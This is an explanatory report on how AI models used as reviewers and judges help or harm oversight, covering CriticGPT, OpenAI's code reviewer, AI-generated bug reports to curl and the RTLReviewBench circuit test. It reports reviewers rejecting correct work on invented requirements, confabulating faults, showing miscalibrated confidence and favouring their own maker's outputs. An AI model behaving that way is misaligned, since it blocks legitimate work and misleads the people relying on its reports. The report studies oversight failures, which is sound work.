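# When a more capable AI reviewer makes oversight worse

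## What reviewers do and how their errors are measured

In AI oversight, a reviewer is a person or model that examines finished work and accepts it, rejects it or comments on it. AI companies and their customers now give much of this job to AI models, expecting a more knowledgeable reviewer to catch more faults than the older check did. It often does, but the final decision can still get worse because a reviewer can also report faults in sound work, which someone then has to act on or overrule.

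*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether twelve AI models could tell if small circuit designs matched their written specifications. The designs were in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. One was a correct circuit for multiplying two four-bit numbers, which shifts one of the numbers to the left and puts the result on an eight-bit wire. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it with a stated confidence of 98%, on the grounds that the shift would cut the result off at four bits. Verilog has a rule like that for other expressions, but here the result takes the width of the wire that receives it, so no bits are lost. The design also passed its simulation.

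Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of the 114 faulty designs in the test and rejected 15 of the 114 correct ones. Mahmud compared its verdicts with simulation results, not with a weaker reviewer's verdicts, so the test shows that it made errors but not that using a stronger reviewer did harm. It still raises the question of how adding a reviewer that knows more can make the final decision worse.

### Language models as judges

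A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. An engineer can use one as a judge by writing a prompt (an instruction in ordinary language) that contains the task, the finished work and a request for a verdict or a score. Older automatic graders often returned only a number, but a language-model judge can write an analysis before its verdict. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often makes the verdict more accurate. Developers use such judges to supply the reward signal for training other models and to grade benchmark answers. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, adds that judges' counts of passes and policy violations inform decisions about releasing a model.

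One reason to use models to check models is that there is so much work to check. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which examines every proposed code change inside the company. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. The other reason is that some work is hard for people to check. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), almost all the models tested were better than a single clinician at telling sound answers to hard medical questions from flawed ones.

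The general problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how people can keep evaluating AI output once checking it directly is too hard or too expensive even for experts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading lab using one of the field's protocols in production. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz uses the term more broadly to mean ensuring that people's ability to verify code grows as fast as AI's ability to write it. OpenAI's reviewer already counts as scalable oversight in that broader sense.

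### Doing a task and reviewing it

A "more capable" reviewer is one that is better at doing the tasks it reviews. The evidence so far is that this ability helps a good deal with reviewing but does not guarantee better reviews.

Sun and colleagues had models solve problems and also pick the better of two answers to the same problems. Models that solved more also judged better on average. When the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt, judging accuracy rose to around 95% for all the models, so not knowing the answer had clearly limited them, but it wasn't the only cause of error. Even on problems that a model had solved correctly, it picked the wrong answer between 14.9% and 35.2% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the worst judge avoided less than a third of the errors it would have made by guessing on these problems.

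Conversely, a model may correctly assess a solution to a problem it fails to solve itself. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes two problems that a model failed to solve, although it correctly judged the benchmark's solutions to be free of errors. This is weak evidence, since a reviewer that passes every solution would also have judged those two correctly.

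A reviewer can also notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Recchia and colleagues found GPT-4o about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the actual error. In an example from Mahmud, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a circuit whose reset worked the wrong way. Neither mentioned the reset, and both objected to a construct that the language allows, but they were still counted as having caught the fault.

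### Confabulation

That objection, like the one to the multiplier, was a confabulation, meaning a specific, plausible and false statement made without intent to deceive. "Hallucination" is the more common word. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, treats confabulation as a natural result of predicting the next word from statistical patterns, which can produce both accurate and inaccurate statements.

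A confabulated fault differs from a lie, because a liar believes the statement is false and makes it to mislead. It also differs from an honest miss, in which a reviewer overlooks a fault and passes the item. If people keep up their other checks, a miss leaves them roughly where they would have been with no reviewer. A confabulated fault sends them looking for a defect that isn't there, and may lead them to spoil sound work.

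The invented faults tend to sound reasonable. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, list constraints that aren't in the specification, runtime failures claimed without evidence, and matters of style treated as requirements. A reviewer's stated confidence doesn't always help distinguish these from real faults, because it can be poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how often the reviewer is right. In Mahmud's test, the open model Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence on 224 of 228 designs but got 48 of the 228 wrong.

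### The four measures and the base rate

A reviewer can accept bad work or reject good work, and a single accuracy score doesn't show how often it makes each error. This report mainly uses four measures.

| Measure | Formula | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | faulty items rejected ÷ all faulty items | recall, sensitivity |
| False rejection rate | correct items rejected ÷ all correct items | false positive rate |
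| Precision | faulty items rejected ÷ all items rejected | positive predictive value |
| Informedness | catch rate − false rejection rate | Youden's J |

The base rate is the share of all items that are faulty. (The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are a trap when comparing papers. For Jin and Chen a false negative is a correct program that the reviewer rejected. For Mahmud it is a bug that the reviewer missed.)

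Catch rate and false rejection rate each look at one kind of item, so changing the mix of faulty and correct items does not by itself move them. Precision does move. With base rate b, catch rate c and false rejection rate f,

precision = bc ÷ (bc + (1 − b)f).

In Mahmud's test, half of the designs were faulty, and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's rejections were of faulty designs. If it missed faulty designs and rejected sound ones at the same rates in a workplace where one design in twenty is faulty, only about 29% of its rejections would be of faulty designs. Benchmarks that pair every correct item with a faulty one, as Jin and Chen's also does, will overstate a reviewer's precision in settings where faults are less common.

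Informedness is zero for a reviewer that rejects at random, and also for one that rejects everything, since its catch rate and false rejection rate are both 100%. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by informedness, or by balanced accuracy, which is the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that when a judge estimates how often two models misbehave, the difference between its estimates is the true difference multiplied by its informedness. A judge with an informedness of 0.5 would report half of the true difference.

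All of these figures depend on knowing which items are really faulty. Jin and Chen measured an average false rejection rate of 41.9% when the prompt asked only for a yes or a no. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) repeated the experiment on audited programs and got 10.6%. Many of the supposedly false rejections were of programs that really were defective, though the labels may not explain the whole drop, because the replication used six reviewers instead of five. Bad labels can also make reviewers look too lax. Half of the "missed bugs" in Mahmud's data came from six designs that failed only because of quirks in the simulator, before Mahmud removed them.

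### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 items come in for review and 50 are faulty. Reviewer X catches 90% of the faulty items and rejects 2% of the correct ones. Reviewer Y catches 98% of the faulty items and rejects 30% of the correct ones.

| | Faults caught | Faults missed | Correct items rejected | Precision | Informedness | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 | 0 | n/a | 0 | 95.0% |
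| Reviewer X | 45 | 5 | 19 | 70% | 0.88 | 97.6% |
| Reviewer Y | 49 | 1 | 285 | 15% | 0.68 | 71.4% |

Y finds four faults that X misses, but it also rejects 266 more correct items. Let M be the harm from a missed fault and F the harm from a false rejection. The total harm from X's errors is then 5M + 19F, and from Y's it is M + 285F. Y is the better choice only if 4M is greater than 266F, which means that a miss must be more than about 66 times as harmful as a false rejection. A flaw that ruins a production run of chips could easily do more harm than 66 unnecessary second looks, but a ratio that high seems unlikely in most everyday review.

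With no review, all 50 faults would be accepted, for a total harm of 50M. Y catches 49 of them (98%) but makes 285 false rejections, so it is better than no review only if a miss does more than about 5.8 times as much harm as a false rejection (285 ÷ 49). For X, the ratio only needs to exceed 0.42.

Informedness gives the two error rates equal weight, which amounts to assuming that a miss is (1 − b) ÷ b times as bad as a false alarm, where b is the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, that is 19 times as bad. Collot and colleagues compare two real judges on 1,000 items, 83 of them violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms; Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. A scores higher on informedness, 0.61 to 0.49, and informedness is the right measure for their purpose of comparing models. For someone acting on each verdict, A is better only if a miss is more than four times as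 bad as a false alarm.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI apply similar reasoning to each comment their code reviewer might make. They want comments that maximise the chance of being right times the loss prevented, minus the effort of a person checking the comment, minus the chance of being wrong times the harm of a false alarm. They accepted a somewhat lower catch rate to get higher precision because they think developers bypass a noisy tool. For the automatic checks that grade a model during training, they instead tolerate more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

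### How a reviewer enters a decision

How much harm a reviewer's errors do, at the same error rates, depends on how its verdict is used. A reviewer may replace an existing check. Hardware teams, for example, are interested in language models partly because a review needs no test program. If a team stops simulating the designs its model passes, the model has replaced simulation for those designs. The harm then depends on how the reviewer's two error rates compare with those of the check it replaced.

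When a reviewer has a veto, an item must pass both the existing check and the reviewer. Adding the veto can only turn acceptances into rejections, so neither the catch rate nor the false rejection rate can fall. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system for open mathematical problems in which a critic model accepts or rejects each proposed solution. The critic kept out incorrect solutions on almost all of the problems. On one problem, it rejected the solution at every stage, though human referees later judged it correct apart from minor revisions. On another, it accepted a solution that the referees rejected. In an automated pipeline, a rejection can block the next step with no referee to reverse it.

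A reviewer may instead advise a person who makes the decision. Its effect then depends on uptake, or how often the person acts on its reports. At OpenAI, authors made a change in response to 52.7% of the code reviewer's comments, though a change does not prove that the comment was right. People can also over-rely on a reviewer, which means they do worse with its wrong advice than they would have done alone. Trębacz and colleagues worry in particular about teams that treat a clean review as a guarantee.

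Finally, a reviewer's comments may go back to the author, human or machine, as a prompt to revise. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared two ways of passing criticism to a model solving mathematics problems, using the same model family and reviewer set-up for both. Useful criticism changed the next answer 33.6% of the time under the first arrangement and 93.5% under the second. The first arrangement also made false alarms easier to resist. Part of the difference between the arrangements comes from their rules for updating and submitting an answer, rather than from how the model responds to criticism.

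## Code critics that report bugs which do not exist

In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than the programmers OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported far more nonexistent bugs than they did.

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) is trained to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater who overlooks a bug can therefore end up rewarding it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how CriticGPT reads a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. A person can keep or discard these comments.

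### Training a critic on sabotaged code

For most of the training data, contractors edited subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They could run an existing critic on the altered code, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find.

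A planted bug gives the raters something definite to look for. Without one, they may struggle to tell whether an obscure complaint is right, or to notice a serious fault that a critique leaves out. Critics that OpenAI trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

Once the bugs were in place, the process had five steps:

1. A critic wrote several critiques of the same piece of code.
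2. The contractor who had planted the bug compared three of these critiques with their own description of it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem", how concise it was and how good it was overall.
3. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings.
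4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
5. When the finished critic reviewed new code, a search procedure generated many candidate critiques and picked one.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without CriticGPT's special training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs.

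### A setting that finds more and invents more

The search in the last step forces the critic to quote a passage and comment on it. It samples four continuations, keeps the two with the best reward-model scores and extends those, for four rounds in all. From the 28 candidates that result, it picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages.

OpenAI chose λ. If λ is zero, the search picks the critique with the best predicted rating, whatever its length. At a higher value, the search can pick a critique with one more comment even if its predicted rating is lower, as long as the difference is less than λ. OpenAI tried four values, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages, and used the value that averaged four passages for most of its results.

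Longer critiques covered more of the real problems but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. Similarly, models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting was best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings at each setting and train a model on each set, which was too expensive.

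One critique contained both kinds of comment. The task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder named "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked only that the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly pointed out that other folders whose names start the same way would also pass. It then objected that the function could only read files, although the task required nothing more, and ended by insisting that the author fix everything on its list.

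A given critic trades precision against catch rate, but better training can improve both. Even before the search was added, CriticGPT scored higher on both than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, when tested on naturally occurring bugs.

### What the contractors added

The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the test. They typically spent about 50 minutes on a review and could run the code. CriticGPT was better than they were at finding bugs in short programs, though McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat it. They attribute the contractors' shortfall mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

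On planted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more than the contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. The margin was smaller on natural errors, which were ChatGPT bugs that a contractor had noticed earlier. McAleese and colleagues published the rates of caught and invented bugs for these as charts, so this section gives only their order.

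| Author of the critique | Coverage of severe problems | Nitpicks and invented bugs | Preferred to a contractor's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest | n/a |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | Similar to CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

Contractors working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone, but they didn't find more real ones. This fits how they worked. OpenAI pre-filled their review forms with CriticGPT's comments, which they often left unchanged or deleted, and they added their own comments less often. They were mostly filtering CriticGPT's output, which can remove false reports without finding new bugs. The filtering was still useful, because no setting of the search gave CriticGPT alone as good a trade-off between coverage and invented bugs.

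All the code in these two test sets contained a known bug, so the results measure how often a critique of faulty code includes an invented fault. They don't measure how often the critic would reject correct code, which later studies tested. The rates of invented faults are also less reliable than the catch rates, because contractors decided which problems were fake, and they agreed less about a critique's other qualities than about whether it mentioned the known bug.

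McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better ratings and so to a better ChatGPT. They tested part of this directly by giving contractors two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, which didn't use the search, did not significantly help them. The researchers had to generate a great many solutions to get any that worked, so they suspect the bugs were too hard for a single critique.

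Another experiment was more encouraging. CriticGPT, again without the search, reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a contractor re-rated the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique did so 6% of the time. Some of the contractors in the 24% may have believed a false critique, and even if every reduction was justified, about three in four of the critic's reports led to no substantial change.

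### OpenAI's production reviewer

Maja Trębacz, who devised CriticGPT's search method, later led the work on the code reviewer that OpenAI now uses. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was made for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. It saw one short piece of code at a time, while the production reviewer can read the whole code base and run programs.

In an evaluation on recent changes to popular open-source projects, GPT-5 found many important problems when it saw only the changed lines, but it also raised many false alarms. When it could also see the rest of the code and run it, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised far fewer false alarms. Special training improved the results further. Access to the rest of the code probably helped because some code looks wrong until the reviewer can see how the rest of the program uses it.

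Letting the reviewer think for longer helped mostly by reducing false alarms and improving calibration, since it already found a large share of the known serious bugs even when it thought only briefly. The test used only problems that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't show whether any new problems the reviewer reported were real.

OpenAI's developers can still tell the reviewer to report only the most critical problems, as many findings as possible, or something in between. The company's default favours precision. Even a correct comment can hinder more than it helps, such as one about a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

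The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted changes now need follow-up bug fixes, but they give no figures. They don't compare the reviewer with human reviewers or with a simpler check, so there is good evidence that developers find it useful but weaker evidence that it improves the code they ship.

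### Invented vulnerabilities at curl

OpenAI could adjust its reviewer to save its developers' time, but an open-source project cannot control the tools used by strangers who send it reports. One such project is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, which runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg founded it and is still a lead developer. From 2019 the project paid for reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker can exploit. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to the Linux news site LWN.

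By January 2024, Stenberg was complaining in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* about reports that people had produced with AI. In May 2025, curl received one about a function that doesn't exist in curl, according to heise online's *cURL maintainer*. Stenberg began to ban people who sent such reports, and wrote in a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison that curl had yet to see "a single valid security report done with AI help". A slide from one of Stenberg's talks describes a report that included made-up processor readings for a crash that does not happen.

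Nothing suggests that these reporters, even with their models, knew curl better than its maintainers, so this part of the story shows the harm false findings do rather than the effect of a stronger reviewer.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports to curl were AI "slop". Only about 5% of all reports described genuine vulnerabilities, so many of the bad reports were not obviously written by AI. Each report occupied three or four members of the security team for between half an hour and three hours, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. At that rate, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours on reports for each vulnerability it confirmed, although the upper figure assumes that every report was a slow one. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl, and a single false report could take up all of that time.

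Stenberg's slides also list lost sleep, worse mental health, less work on the rest of the project, and the risk that the team will reject a real report. If that happens, the extra reviewers have made the team worse at catching real bugs, even though nobody has removed a check. Stenberg gives no count of such cases.

The curl project tried several remedies before it ended its rewards for bug reports on February 1, 2026. LWN reports that the project added a form asking people to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Stenberg also banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. In January, seven reports came in within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. None of the 20 reports since the start of the year described a vulnerability, though some described ordinary bugs.

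### Accurate reports and the work they bring

By then, AI tools were already finding real bugs in curl. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that scans with products from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the eight to ten months before May 2026. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities.

The reports from outsiders changed in March 2026. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The team was again confirming about 15% or 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, around the level before the flood of slop, while the number of reports had doubled from 2025. Better models probably explain much of the improvement. The end of the rewards may have helped too, but the two changes came too close together to separate their effects using curl's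 figures.

Some findings were still false. In May the curl project received a scan by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it was good at finding security flaws. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, the security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, almost none of them false.

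A much more valuable report came in September from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks open-source projects for security flaws. It found a memory error in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The curl team confirmed the error within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that curl had rated high severity. A maintainer who ignored all AI reports because earlier ones had described bugs that did not exist would have left it unfixed.

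By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the reward programme had produced between 2019 and July 2025. For each one, the team has to check the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, work out when the bug first appeared and publish an advisory. Stenberg wrote in May that more than one report was arriving each day and that they took up almost all his working time. The project refused to take any reports in July. Its maintainers went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation, and Stenberg called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while. In October they began to handle minor vulnerabilities in public, which Stenberg said was partly in the hope that other people would share the work.

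In November OSS Scanner sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision was 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for real problems of any kind. Most of its errors now exaggerated a real problem rather than reporting one that did not exist. The 11% figure was also low partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. The one completely wrong finding suggested a fix that would have replaced correct code with the vulnerability it warned about.

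A false finding burdens curl much less when it comes as a comment on a proposed change. The project uses AI reviewers there alongside human ones, and Stenberg writes that the AI reviewers' mistakes are easy to dismiss. He considers human reviews much better overall. But on complicated changes, the AI reviewers can often find another issue or two after the people have run out of objections, and more often than not these are worth fixing.

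## Reviewers that reject correct code

CriticGPT's main tests did not show how often it would reject correct code. Mahmud built RTLReviewBench, the benchmark that includes the four-bit multiplier, to measure both this error and missed bugs.

### Matched pairs

The benchmark contains 114 pairs of Verilog modules (self-contained pieces of a circuit), each between 6 and 134 lines long. The two modules in a pair share a specification, but one passes its simulation and the other fails. In 97 pairs the faulty module is a failed attempt by a code-writing model, and in the other 17 an engineer planted the fault. The reviewer sees the specification and one module at a time, and can't run the code. It answers "correct" or "buggy", or abstains, and gives its confidence and a short reason.

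A reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of faulty modules, so the test needs correct modules as well. Pairing each faulty module with a correct version of the same design also stops a reviewer from scoring well by rejecting whatever looks complicated. Mahmud therefore reports how often each model judged both modules in a pair correctly. A reviewer that rejected everything would score 0% on this measure, and one that guessed would score about 25%. GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the bugs but judged both modules correctly in only 40% of the pairs.

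Using mostly real bugs also affected how many the models missed. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had a second faulty version, made by automatically changing a single operator or value. The models missed the real bugs in 28 of 504 cases, but the artificial ones in only 9 of 504. They rejected the correct version about equally often in both tests.

### Twelve reviewers compared

Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. The table shows eight of the models, with informedness calculated from Mahmud's counts.

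| Reviewer | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Both modules judged correctly | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 93.9% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 86.8% | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 87.7% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 57.9% | 0.58 |
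| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 0.32 |

Altogether, the twelve models made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs. The less accurate models account for most of that imbalance. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama and Gemma made 219 of the false rejections, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both about 97% accurate, together made eight and missed five bugs.

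Mahmud didn't measure how well the models design circuits, so the test can't show whether a more capable designer is a worse reviewer. It does show that a model's place in its maker's range is a poor guide to how often it rejects correct code. Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, rejected 2 correct modules, while the larger Sonnet rejected 13. But the Haiku version tested was newer than the Sonnet version, and models from different companies differ in even more ways.

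A fairer comparison favours the stronger model. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* replicates Jin and Chen's experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, while Haiku 5.5, a weaker model from the same release, rejected 18.6% with the same prompt.

Answer length separates Mahmud's models by false rejection rate more neatly than price does. The five with the highest rates typically wrote fewer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. The other seven wrote or reasoned for several hundred tokens and rejected between 2% and 16% of the correct modules. Extended thinking, a setting that makes the model reason before it answers, left Haiku's accuracy unchanged at 222 of 228 modules, possibly because Haiku already wrote nearly 500 tokens per answer without it.

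On some other tasks, models are too lenient. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether C programs had properties such as always finishing. All 14 were better at confirming that a property held than at noticing that it didn't, and four missed more than half of the violations. In about a quarter of the misses, the model found the bug and then explained it away. Model size didn't predict these results either.

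### Why the models rejected correct circuits

Mahmud found three recurring causes: misapplied language rules, invented requirements and objections to legal style.

The multiplier is an example of a misapplied rule. It works like long multiplication. For each 1 in the second number, the circuit shifts a copy of the first number left by that digit's position and adds it to the total. To multiply 15 by 8, which are 1111 and 1000 in binary, it shifts 1111 left by three places to get 1111000, or 120. If Verilog kept only four bits, the result would be 1000, or 8.

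Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted that error, but it doesn't occur here because the eight-bit wire sets the width. Verilog widens the number before shifting it, so all seven digits fit. The prediction would have been right if the shift had been inside a pair of braces, which join several values into one, because Verilog works out the width of each value in braces separately.

The invented requirements were mostly about timing and resets. A model might reject a module for responding one clock cycle too late when the specification set no such deadline. Some of the style objections were to constructs that SystemVerilog, the newer form of Verilog, allows.

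Five of the models made 86 false rejections, 61 of which came from GPT-4.1 mini. Mahmud attributed 38 of the 86 to errors about things such as widths and state encoding, 30 to timing and reset conventions, and 15 to objections to dialect and similar matters. In the other three, the model's explanation contradicted its verdict.

All twelve models rightly rejected one module that was supposed to be correct. Its circuit didn't follow a table in the specification, and the simulation hadn't caught the difference. So 12 of the 325 false rejections, including one of Haiku's two, weren't reviewer errors.

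Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 cases in which a model rejected a Python program that their benchmarks labelled correct. In 48%, the stated objection was faulty logic, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on requirements that the model had added, and complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of these programs really were defective, so the percentages describe the models' objections and can't be read as the causes of their mistakes.

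### Checking the stated reasons

A reviewer can get credit for catching a bug even when the reason it gives is wrong, as with the circuit whose reset GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 overlooked. If the author fixes only the fault the reviewer describes, the real bug remains.

Mahmud had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the reasons given for all 1,309 correct rejections. He gave them both modules and the output of the failed simulation, but didn't tell them which model had written each reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. About 94% of the reasons identified the real fault, and 50 cited a fault that didn't exist. A person checked those 50 and agreed about 48.

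GPT-4.1 rejected most of the correct modules, but it also identified the real fault in 103 of the 112 faulty modules it rejected. Llama identified the real fault in only 47 of the 84 faulty modules it rejected, or 41% of all the faulty modules.

One faulty module was supposed to store the last nine inputs by moving each bit along one place, but eight of the bits never moved. Haiku accepted it and described it as holding the last nine inputs. Gemma rejected it, but only for lacking an extra delay stage on the output, which the correct version doesn't have either.

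Using models to check reasons also introduces errors. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet both rated explanations more favourably when they came from another model by the same maker, by up to nine percentage points in Sonnet's case.

The result also depends on what counts as a correct reason. On one set of faulty programs, Jin and Chen found that GPT-4o's explanations described the symptom correctly 98% of the time but the type of bug only 59% of the time. The replication instead measured whether an explanation identified the change that made the program faulty, and 99.5% did, according to its model judges. Its reviewers were newer, which may explain part of the difference, but a reviewer can also point to the right line without putting the bug in the benchmark's category.

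### Reason before verdict

Mahmud's standard prompt asks for the verdict before the reason. A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so the reason can't change the verdict. In 15 answers, the reason contradicted the verdict. Gemma passed one circuit, then wrote that it was buggy because it computed a different logical function from the one in the specification.

Mahmud tried a prompt that put the reason first and also told the model to trace the circuit's signals step by step. All 15 contradictions disappeared, and the model judged each of those modules correctly. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma improved the most, so Mahmud tested the two changes separately on them. These are averages for the three models:

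| Prompt | Correct modules rejected | Bugs missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 50% | 2.6% | 74% |
| Verdict first, with tracing | 51% | 2.9% | 72% |
| Reason first | 28% | 8.8% | 81% |
| Reason first, with tracing | 18% | 8.8% | 87% |

Tracing helped only when it came before the verdict. The new prompt also made the two GPT-4.1 models miss more bugs. With both changes, GPT-4.1 mini made 40 fewer false rejections but missed 13 more bugs. If one module in twenty were faulty and the model's error rates stayed the same, a missed bug would have to do more than about 58 times as much harm as a false rejection for the new prompt to be worse.

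Models that already reasoned at length changed little. In other studies, whether the verdict or the reason came first mattered less or had a different effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two small models check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate order in five of eight settings. It also made the models more likely to pass an answer, whereas with circuits it made models more likely to reject. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate critique may sway a verdict given after it. In a fact-checking test in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), changing the order moved the accuracy of three models by less than three percentage points, and one did slightly worse with the reason first.

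### Prompts that ask for more

Jin and Chen asked five models whether programs met their requirements, using three versions of a prompt. The first called for only a verdict, the second for a verdict and an explanation, and the third for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. In the third version, the model had to give its verdict first, so it couldn't use the explanation or the fix to reach it.

With that prompt, GPT-4o rejected 120 of 164 correct programs on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, up from 43. The number of bugs it missed fell from four to zero. Across all the models and benchmarks, the average false rejection rate rose from 42% to 61%. But when the prompt asked only for an explanation, Mistral Small rejected fewer correct HumanEval programs than before and missed more bugs.

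Jin and Chen think that asking for explanations and corrections biases models towards finding fault. A request for a fix suggests that the code is wrong, and it can affect the verdict even if it comes later in the prompt, because a model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything.

The replication found the same effect in six newer models, but much smaller. Their false rejection rate rose from 10.6% to 16.0%, or from 3.7% to 5.9% after further corrections to the labels. The original labels were seriously flawed because the released tests for the largest of the three benchmarks defined checks but never ran them, so every function that loaded passed. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because the search for mislabelled programs concentrated on those the reviewers had rejected.

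If 10 of 100 submitted programs were faulty, the fuller prompt would, by the replication's estimate, cause about two more false rejections but also produce about nine fixes that passed the tests. A developer might accept the extra false rejections to get the fixes, but an automated system that uses only the verdict would gain almost nothing.

### Repeated votes

Another common remedy is to ask the same model several times and take the majority verdict. This works well if the errors are independent. In that case, if each verdict had a 16% chance of being wrong, a majority of five would be wrong only about 3% of the time.

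In Mahmud's test, GPT-5.4's individual answers were wrong about 16% of the time, and the majority vote of five answers was wrong 17% of the time. All five answers were wrong on 28 of the 228 modules. Voting didn't help Haiku 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash either, since each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% or 94% of the modules.

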